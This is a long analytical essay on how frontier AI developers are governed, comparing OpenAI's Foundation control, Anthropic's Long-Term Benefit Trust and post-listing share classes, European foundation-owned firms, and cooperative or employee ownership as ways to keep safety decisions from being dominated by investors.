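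OpenAI kept its Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and like-minded project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general insisted that the operating company adopt the Charter. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain questions whether it is legally binding.

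Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but if the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares and opposed a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. Shareholders also can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation fills the empty seats. Still, they could remove a director for putting the mission first, and this gets easier as the Foundation's percentage falls.

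The rule on dismissing the chief executive protects Sam Altman more directly. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relayed an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, who found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive. Now just over a third of the company's outside directors can block a dismissal. The Foundation could get around them by replacing directors first, but that would add a step for a board that wanted to act quickly in a crisis.

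California's attorney general can enforce the agreement in court, and neither side can end it alone. Company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available twice a year. Before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, California gets 21 days to investigate, using experts at the Foundation's expense. This notice period doesn't give the state a veto, however, and the Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock. The arrangement protects the mission much better from investors than from the Foundation's own directors.

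### What the Foundation owns

At closing, the Foundation's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft's 27 per cent was worth about $135 billion, according to Sherwood News, but Microsoft appoints no directors, and its influence comes from contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

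The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity", and the amount grows as the price rises further. The Foundation's stake at closing implied a company value of about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The warrant returns some of the much larger share of an extreme success that the charity lost when the caps were removed.

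Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the tenfold trigger gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so a boom that collapses before then would earn nothing, which weakens the objection. But a warrant also rewards gambling. Suppose a careful strategy would multiply the share price by eight, while a reckless one would have an equal chance of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares would have the same expected value under both, but the warrant could pay out only under the reckless strategy.

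The 2026 funding rounds raised the value of the Foundation's stake but reduced its percentage. In February OpenAI said the new round had raised the value of the stake to more than $180 billion. The round closed on March 31 with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). These figures imply a holding of about 21 per cent, or less if the $180 billion included the warrant. The Decoder (2026) relayed a report that the Foundation could also sell several billion dollars' worth of its shares in the round. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported for the latest fundraising, 21 per cent would be worth about $260 billion.

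None of this changed who appoints the directors. The OpenAI Foundation appears to have kept control of the company, despite an online claim that it lost control in April 2026. In June, OpenAI still described the Foundation as appointing every director, and the Foundation repeated that it controls the company when it announced a new director that summer.

The public has so far received very little of this wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, more than the net assets of Harvard University. It gave away about $41 million that year. In March, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) promised at least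 $1 billion over the following year. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

That is about 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not one. It also needs time to hire staff and can't spend shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that much of its wealth is unrealised.

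A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work that safety and alignment would require. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid growing public fear of AI disasters.

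The delay is weak evidence that the mission took priority over investors' interests, though supporters might see it that way. Altman, not the Foundation's board, announced it, and Friar had told employees that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. As Marketplace pointed out, private investors also like a company to list late, because they can make more money before the public can buy in.

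### Foundation-owned companies elsewhere

OpenAI's arrangement is unusual in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops most private foundations from holding more than 20 per cent of a business, but common in northern Europe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 per cent of the capital of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and about 77 per cent of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer's founder set up in 1876 to support science, has about 30 per cent of Carlsberg's capital and roughly three-quarters of its votes.

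Carlsberg has already faced OpenAI's current problem of how to raise money without losing control. The Carlsberg Foundation's rules once required it to hold a majority of the company's capital, so the brewer could not issue many new shares. In 2007 the foundation changed the rules so that it only had to keep a majority of the votes and a quarter of the capital. A year later, Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control but gave up some of its claim on the profits.

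Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has done much of the research on foundation-owned companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that those listed on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well and no outsider can buy the company and replace its managers. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owner.

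These studies are observational, and founders tend to leave strong companies to foundations, so selection may explain some of the companies' success. The studies still give good grounds to think that a foundation can own a large company without ruining it, which answers one common worry. But they measure profits, debt and survival, so they don't test whether a foundation makes a company act against its financial interest for the sake of outsiders.

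In October 2025, the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk used its power much as an impatient investor would have. The company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair.

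A drug maker's mission also clashes less with its profits. The mission is meant to help the people who buy insulin, so selling more of it usually serves both aims. A regulator decides whether a new drug is safe enough to sell, and competitors have to wait for the same approval. A foundation that owns a drug maker therefore rarely has to choose between caution and market share. Conflicts still arise, especially over price. Novo Nordisk charged high list prices for insulin in the United States for years before it announced large cuts in 2023 under political pressure.

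The conflict is smaller still at a brewery or a chocolate maker, where the charity's mission concerns how it spends the dividends. The charity can pursue profit and then pay for laboratories or schools. OpenAI's Foundation also makes grants, but its mission is mainly about the product itself, so it may have to tell the company to release a model late, or not at all, while rivals carry on. The Danish companies and Hershey provide little evidence of how a foundation behaves in that position.

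A state attorney general can obstruct a charitable trust that tries to sell a company it controls, as happened at Hershey. A trust that supports a school for poor children controls the American chocolate maker through supervoting shares. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company to spread the trust's risk, because more than half of its investments were in Hershey stock. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court. The trustees abandoned the sale. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from share price movements that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust.

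The attorney general was supposed to represent the children, but he also answered to voters who worked at the factory. California's memorandum could create the same conflict. Its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and its opening paragraphs mention the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. If a dangerous model were also a great commercial success, the officials who represent humanity in court would have local reasons to let OpenAI sell it.

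### The same people on both boards

The main objection to OpenAI's version of foundation control is that most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors did, including Altman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Both attorneys general wanted the Foundation to have a second director from outside the company's board within a year.

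The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021 and thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. He joined the safety committee but has no vote on the company's board. The Foundation also appointed David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board that the Foundation is supposed to supervise, so they vote on whether to replace themselves.

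Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman's claim overlooks the nonprofit's dismissal of Altman in 2023, though Altman returned within days. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of Californian nonprofits, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Not For Private Gain argued more carefully that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them does nothing for the mission but does protect them and the company's managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Foundation control could then work much like a founder's supervoting shares.

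OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission and the business moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a separate board that met a few times a year would depend on the company for nearly everything it knew about a new model, and could easily be too trusting or too alarmed. A director on both boards sees the company's plans early enough to change them. OpenAI has also agreed to annual training for the shared directors on which duties apply in which role, although the company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

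In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. They think this distance leads a foundation's directors to judge the business by its results, as outside investors would. Separate boards would therefore probably supervise OpenAI more strictly, but unless the separate directors cared about safety, they might only be stricter about profits.

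Separate directors would not remove the other part of the objection, that the Foundation's wealth depends on the share price. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion on paper at the latest valuation, or 26 times the grants it approved in eight months. The directors wouldn't lose that money themselves, but they would have less to spend on curing diseases and fewer programmes to announce.

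The safety rule should deal with this, because it forbids directors to consider any stockholder's financial interests, including the Foundation's. But a director can describe the same money as part of the mission. If AGI should benefit all of humanity and the Foundation spends its dividends on Alzheimer's research, then losing that money looks like a loss to humanity. The attorneys general could challenge such reasoning only if they learned of it, so Not For Private Gain recommends that the committee record its reasons when it decides on a release. It also recommends giving the committee full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors can't check the work of thousands of employees.

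Bosch, the German engineering company, avoids the conflict by separating voting control from the right to profits. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares and receives the dividends, but it has no votes. A separate trust has nearly all the votes and almost no claim on the profits. The equivalent at OpenAI would be to leave the Foundation its shares and give the Class N stock to a body that owned nothing else in the company.

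## The case for a trust that elects the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much like Bosch's voting trust. Its members own no shares in Anthropic, and the trust has no claim on profits, but it elects four of the company's seven directors. Supporters of this arrangement accept that investors will supply the money and may get very rich from it. They object only to investors also choosing most of the people who oversee decisions about safety.

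Anthropic first described the trust in detail in 2023, as a remedy for directors answering only to shareholders. PBC status alone did not solve this, so the company added "a different kind of stockholder", which can hire and fire directors as a large investor can but gains nothing when the share price rises. The trustees could, for example, make sure executives have good reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. In July, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "providing a check" on how the company develops and deploys AI.

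Trustees who halted a valuable model would lose no money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could lose billions on paper. Trustees also have no grants to hand out, so they can't easily persuade themselves that a hasty release is worthwhile because it will pay for medical research. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to charities and may support workers who lose their jobs to AI. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this fund is separate from the trust.

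The design also rests on the founders' belief that safety and profit go hand in hand. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped draft the trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders think Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, the trustees will seldom need to overrule anyone. But trustees who share this belief have a standing reason to approve the next release, since a company that falls behind would lose its influence over everyone else's safety.

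### From the trustees to the chief executive

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue them for mismanaging it. Delaware also allows a purpose trust, in which the trustees serve an aim instead, and Anthropic chose this form. The trust's purpose matches the company's. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's rules are stricter for decisions about safety and security, in which its directors may consider only the mission.

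A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue to enforce it, so someone else needs that right. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives it to the company itself, which the trustees supervise, and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither represents the public, and no one else has a clear right to take the trustees to court. By contrast, state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's Foundation because it is a charity.

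The trustees' main power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created after a funding round in 2023. The stock lets them elect and remove directors, at first for only one of five board seats. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic phased in this power partly because it wanted room to correct an experiment. It also thought a young company works best with few people in charge, and that checks matter more once its products affect society more.

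Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The charter set the last expansion of the trust's right to elect directors for May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was sooner. The fundraising condition was met first, and in November 2024 the trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors. It had been slow to use its earlier rights. The trustees were supposed to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats.

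Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Trustees now choose their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay.

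In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

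Trustees have no laboratory of their own, so they depend on what the company tells them. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

The trust also gets advance notice of some major actions. Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give it five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent, though he said he did not know what the downsides would be for the company. Five days is a short time to study a merger, and California's attorney general gets 21 days to examine a change of control at OpenAI. But Anthropic's trustees can do more with the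 time, because they can replace directors before the deal closes.

The trustees cannot block a release or dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that under Anthropic's prospectus their authority works only through the board. Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees think needs more testing. If the other three directors back the executives, all four of the trust's directors have to vote for a delay. If one of the four disagreed, the trustees would have to remove that director, find a replacement and wait for another vote, while the executives pointed out what each week was costing. The same four votes could replace a chief executive who ignored the board.

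### Votes and profits after the listing

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no special voting power. Weinberg and Pau reported that by August outside funding had reduced chief executive Dario Amodei's stake to roughly 2 per cent. Each of his six co-founders owned about the same amount. New shareholders could have outvoted them on everything except the directors the trust elects, so Anthropic gave the founders extra votes as part of the listing, and its shares now come in five classes.

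| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
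| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors, and generally has no other vote | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock has no connection to OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation its power over OpenAI's board. When a partner sells its Anthropic Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four can win any general vote, including the elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. According to the prospectus, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, new shares cannot dilute the founders' votes or the trust's. The prospectus describes the combination as having no direct precedent among public companies.

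Investors have lost some of the board representation that the 2023 design gave them. That year, Anthropic created a seat for those who bought shares in that year's round and later ones, so that their perspective would always be represented. Now the trust elects four directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three.

The trust's power has also had a side effect that its supporters probably did not want. Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, notes that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is Dario Amodei's sister and also chairs the board. The members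 of the board's separate safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The prospectus also provides that, after most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This slows down anyone who tries to take over the board by winning shareholder elections. If the Class T stock ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but this is a fairly weak safeguard because directors have wide discretion over how they balance the mission with profit.

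### Who can end the trust

Anthropic's 2023 announcement described a termination vote, which it called a "failsafe", that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It planned to raise the required majorities as the trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

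Morley and colleagues list two other ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change at any time. The trustees and directors could do so only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees could have chosen the directors whose consent they needed.

Accounts of the termination vote differ because they describe different periods. The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024 set the threshold at 85 per cent of the voting power. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported that, after the listing in November 2026, termination requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights.

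| Period | What ending or changing the trust's powers required |
|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | 75% of the general vote; or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares |
| From November 2025, under the old charter | 85% of the general vote; or 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
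| After the listing | All seven co-founders, plus a majority of shareholders with voting rights |

The Series A shares went to Anthropic's first investors in 2021, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. Giving this group its own vote modestly protected the mission.

The old charter also required the approval of at least three-quarters of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three. On a board of seven, it meant six, including at least three of the trust's four. The trustees could have removed any director who was about to vote against them. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the trust a lot of protection against changes to the charter. He was less sure about the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

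Investors probably could not have ended the trust on their own even then. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's stake at 3.6 to 3.7 per cent of the Class A shares just before the listing, or about a quarter for all seven. If votes were divided roughly the same way under the old charter, everyone else together had about 75 per cent, and at least three founders would have had to join them to reach 85 per cent. The alternative route required 75 per cent of the founders' shares, so with equal stakes, six of the seven would have had to agree.

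Today any one of the seven founders can keep the trust in place by refusing to end it. It is unclear from NPR's account whether the founders also need other shareholders' votes. If the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority, its 50.1 per cent is enough, and the founders can end the trust by themselves if they all agree. If only Class A shares count, the founders have had about 22 per cent of the votes since the listing and need roughly another 28 per cent from other holders.

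Employees might supply much of the difference. NPR puts the equity held by Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. If that figure excludes the founders' shares and the employees' shares can vote, employees could supply nearly all the missing votes or even more than are needed. If it includes the founders' shares, founders and employees together would still fall well short and would also have to persuade outside funds.

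The rule change has altered whom the termination vote protects. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), written before Anthropic published its prospectus, Harvard Law School researchers Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the vote a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors fire the trustees. Investors can no longer do that unless every founder joins them. In effect, the founders now control the switch, and investors may have a vote on whether the founders can use it.

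The trustees gained from this too, because the new rule protects them from any group of investors, however large, as long as one founder supports them. That gave them a good reason to consent, and under the procedures Morley and colleagues describe, Anthropic would have needed either their consent or a supermajority of stockholders to rewrite the rule.

### Whether the trustees could defy the company

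Stein-Perlman warned in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic boasted about it without saying how many stockholders could override it or who held those votes. The clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust also sounded to him like an easy way to subvert it. Reading the charter reassured him a little, and he later concluded that the voting thresholds looked "super reasonable". Someone independent of Anthropic told him that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

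He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider read it and report any serious concerns. The request is reasonable, because the public cannot judge a safeguard that depends on undisclosed terms, and a rival would learn little from seeing them.

He also complained about empty seats. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and the trustees had replaced neither when Stein-Perlman wrote that summer. The trust was short of members again in August 2026, with only three, while Anthropic prepared its listing and the founders' new voting rights. A trust with two vacancies can still elect directors, but it has fewer people to examine the company's proposals.

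One of those vacancies arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, gave up his seat that month to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But trustees who might later want to work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, which is the kind of incentive the ban on owning shares is supposed to prevent. Barring former trustees from joining Anthropic for several years would be a simple remedy.

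Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR about a more serious weakness. If trustees and executives disagreed over whether to delay an advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Both groups now have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion, and other employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. Tallarita expects that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will put pressure on the company.

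The founders could influence the trustees without holding the vote. Trustees who expected to lose their powers after a confrontation might avoid one, and they might choose directors whom the founders would not mind. Nobody outside the company could tell this apart from agreement. But the threat works only if the founders are unanimous, so trustees who know that even one founder shares their concern about a model can act despite the threat.

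Defenders of the termination vote reply that without one there might be no trust at all. Fried and Reiter argue that investors take a serious risk by buying shares in a company whose guardians answer to nobody, and that Anthropic's termination vote limits the damage trustees can do. They concede that it also makes trustees less able to pursue the mission and more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will appoint guardians whom investors cannot remove. If so, a weak trust should be compared with ordinary investor control, which offers outsiders even less protection.

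The listing complicates this defence. Investors bought a record amount of stock even though they could not remove the trustees on their own. Some may have wanted shares in a fast-growing AI company and ignored its governance. But those who read the prospectus could have reasoned that seven people with more than $20 billion each would step in if the trustees were about to ruin the business. The founders' wealth makes the trust tolerable to investors for the same reason it worries Tallarita, which is that it gives the founders a motive to stop the trustees.

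Anthropic's supporters would answer that the founders care about more than their wealth. They left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safety, and the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe and will stay under human control, whatever the business or political pressure. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them hold back a powerful model, Claude Mythos, for several months. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time.

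We learn little about the trust from that episode, because founders who wanted to hold back a model could have done so without trustees. The trust matters more when the founders disagree. Suppose the chief executive and four colleagues wanted to release a model and the other two thought it was dangerous. The five could cast the Class F share as they liked and control three board seats, but the trustees could use their four seats to order a delay. The two dissenters could then protect the trust by refusing to end it. In an ordinary founder-controlled company, the five could have released the model despite the dissenters' objections.

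If all seven founders thought the trustees were wrong, the trust would have much less protection, and perhaps none. Anthropic could argue that seven people who founded a company out of concern for safety are unlikely to all be wrong about it, and that the failsafe exists in case trustees turn out to be incompetent. But the founders would be judging a dispute about their own decisions, and their fortunes would depend on the result.

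The balance will also shift as founders retire or die. Only founders who remain in Founder LLC can vote in it, and if the rule for ending the trust works the same way, unanimous approval will become easier to get with every departure. The trust would then be easiest to end when only one or two founders were left, unless Anthropic's rules transfer the right to approve to someone else.

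## The case for cooperative, employee or public ownership

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors. Advocates of wider ownership object that both groups act for the public although the public never chose them. These advocates would give all or a large part of the company to the people who build AI, use it, supply its training data or live with its effects. No frontier developer is a cooperative, so the evidence for and against this view comes from economic theory, cooperatives in other industries and recent proposals.

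### Who should own AI, and why

One argument is that millions of people helped make the technology. Developers train their models on other people's writing, pictures and code, mostly without paying them. Anthropic's leaders discussed this in the company's first year, according to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). An internal memo from 2021, which became public through a copyright lawsuit, proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who supplied the data hold equity. Dario Amodei noted in the margin that the industry might end up there anyway, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

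No AI company has adopted the idea. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of shared property, blames competition, because a company that paid for data would lose ground to rivals that took it for free. Antitrust law deters writers and artists from bargaining for payment as a group. RadicalxChange wants Congress to exempt them, as it exempted farmers in 1922.

Another argument is that workers know the most. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, points out that employees exposed the frauds at Enron and at the blood-testing company Theranos, and proposes that employees elect the boards of AI companies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the race between developers to owners who want growth, and recommends cooperatives and not-for-profit companies. It also argues that, because AI affects everyone, there is a strong case for nationalising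 development or moving it to an international laboratory like CERN, the physics centre funded by its member states.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests that existing developers set up worker committees and a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a seat on the board. This would give workers and the public a say without making them owners, so investors would have less reason to resist it but could also ignore it more easily.

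### How a cooperative works

Members of a cooperative usually have one vote each and share its surplus according to how much they bought, sold or worked. Suppose an AI developer were a cooperative owned by its customers, with sales of $20 billion and a surplus of $1 billion. If it paid out the whole surplus, each member would get back 5 per cent of what they had spent. A hospital group that spent $200 million would receive $10 million and a student who spent $200 would receive $10, but each would have one vote.

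Capital in a cooperative earns only a limited return. The Capper-Volstead Act, the 1922 law that lets American farmers sell their crops together, requires each association either to give every member a single vote or to pay no more than 8 per cent a year on its capital. At that rate, a $1 million investment would earn $80,000 a year. It would take 1,250 years to earn the $100 million that OpenAI's profit cap allowed its first investors on the same sum. Cooperatives therefore get most of their money from members, past surpluses and loans.

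### Hansmann's theory of the cheapest owner

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, has the best-known explanation of why some industries have many cooperatives and others have none. In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), he observes that a company's owners are nearly always its "patrons", meaning people who already deal with it as workers, customers, suppliers or providers of capital. An ordinary company is, in his terms, a cooperative of the people who supply capital.

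Patrons who don't own the company have to deal with it by contract, which can have drawbacks. The company may be a monopoly, or it may trap customers who have built their business around it. Customers may be unable to judge what they are buying, or a contract may run for so long that it becomes a gamble. If patrons own the company, it no longer has a reason to exploit them. But ownership has its own drawbacks, because owners bear the risk, have to supervise the managers and must agree with one another.

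The cheapest owner is the group *j* for which this sum is smallest:

cost of ownership by group *j* + the contracting costs of all groups when group *j* owns the company

With invented figures, in billions of dollars a year, the calculation might look like this:

| Owner | Cost of owning | Customers' contracting costs | Workers' contracting costs | Investors' contracting costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
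| Customers | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Workers | 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Investors | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Investors are the cheapest owners here even though customers would save $6 billion by owning the company themselves.

Hansmann thinks disagreement among owners often determines which form of ownership works best. Farm cooperatives usually handle a single crop so that their members want the same things, even though selling several would be safer. Worker-owned firms tend to belong to one kind of worker, such as bus drivers or senior lawyers. Investors have an advantage as owners because nearly all of them want their shares to be worth more.

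### Customers or workers as owners of a frontier developer

Some of Hansmann's reasons for customer ownership do apply to AI. A software company that builds its product on one developer's model may face a sudden price rise or competition from the developer itself. It also can't easily check whether the developer has switched it to a cheaper model. Many banks were similarly reluctant to depend on the Visa card system when it belonged to Bank of America, a rival, so Bank of America sold it to the banks that used it. Businesses that rely on the same AI model could own its developer in the same way, and this is probably the most practical form of cooperative.

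The customers of a frontier developer have much less in common than those banks did. An army, a primary school and a drug company want different things from the next model and would disagree about what is too dangerous to release. The developer also has to cut off customers who use its models for fraud or hacking. Hansmann notes that hardware shops often own the company whose brand they share but fast-food restaurants rarely do. He suggests this is probably because fast-food chains must be ready to expel restaurants with poor standards, and co-owners find it hard to expel one another. An AI developer owned by its customers might likewise be too lenient with members who misused its models.

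Researchers and engineers at a single company have more in common, much as the partners in a law firm do. But law firms need little capital, and their partners can supply it. Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure come to about $169 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Customers could not easily supply the capital either. If 100 million of them each paid $100 to join, they would raise $10 billion, or about 1 per cent of those commitments.

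Hansmann's sum leaves out harm to people who have no dealings with the company. Suppose investor ownership in the example above also caused $15 billion a year of harm to strangers, and worker ownership would prevent it. Worker ownership would then cost society less, at $22 billion against $27 billion, but the company's patrons would still choose investors. The absence of cooperatives in an industry is therefore no evidence that they would be worse for the public. But the theory gives no reason to expect that workers or customers would prevent the harm. Customers might even press for an earlier release, since they would get a cheap, powerful model while strangers bore most of the risk.

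### Capital and risk in existing cooperatives

Banks offer the best comparison because cooperatives and shareholder-owned companies compete in the same business. *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability* (Hesse and Čihák, 2007) examined about 16,600 banks in 29 countries, some 3,000 of them cooperatives. It measured how far each bank was from insolvency by adding its capital to its average profit and dividing the total by how much the profit varied. The cooperative banks had less capital and lower profits, but their profits were so steady that they were safer overall.

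*Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry* (Esty, 1997) followed American savings associations from 1982 to 1988. Those that switched from depositor to shareholder ownership then invested in riskier assets, and their profits varied more. Comparing the same institutions before and after a switch gives better evidence that ownership changes behaviour than comparing different institutions, but the associations that wanted to take more risk may have been the ones that chose to switch.

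A cooperative developer might therefore be more careful with its own money, but it would not necessarily protect other people's safety, since the depositors in these studies were protecting their own savings.

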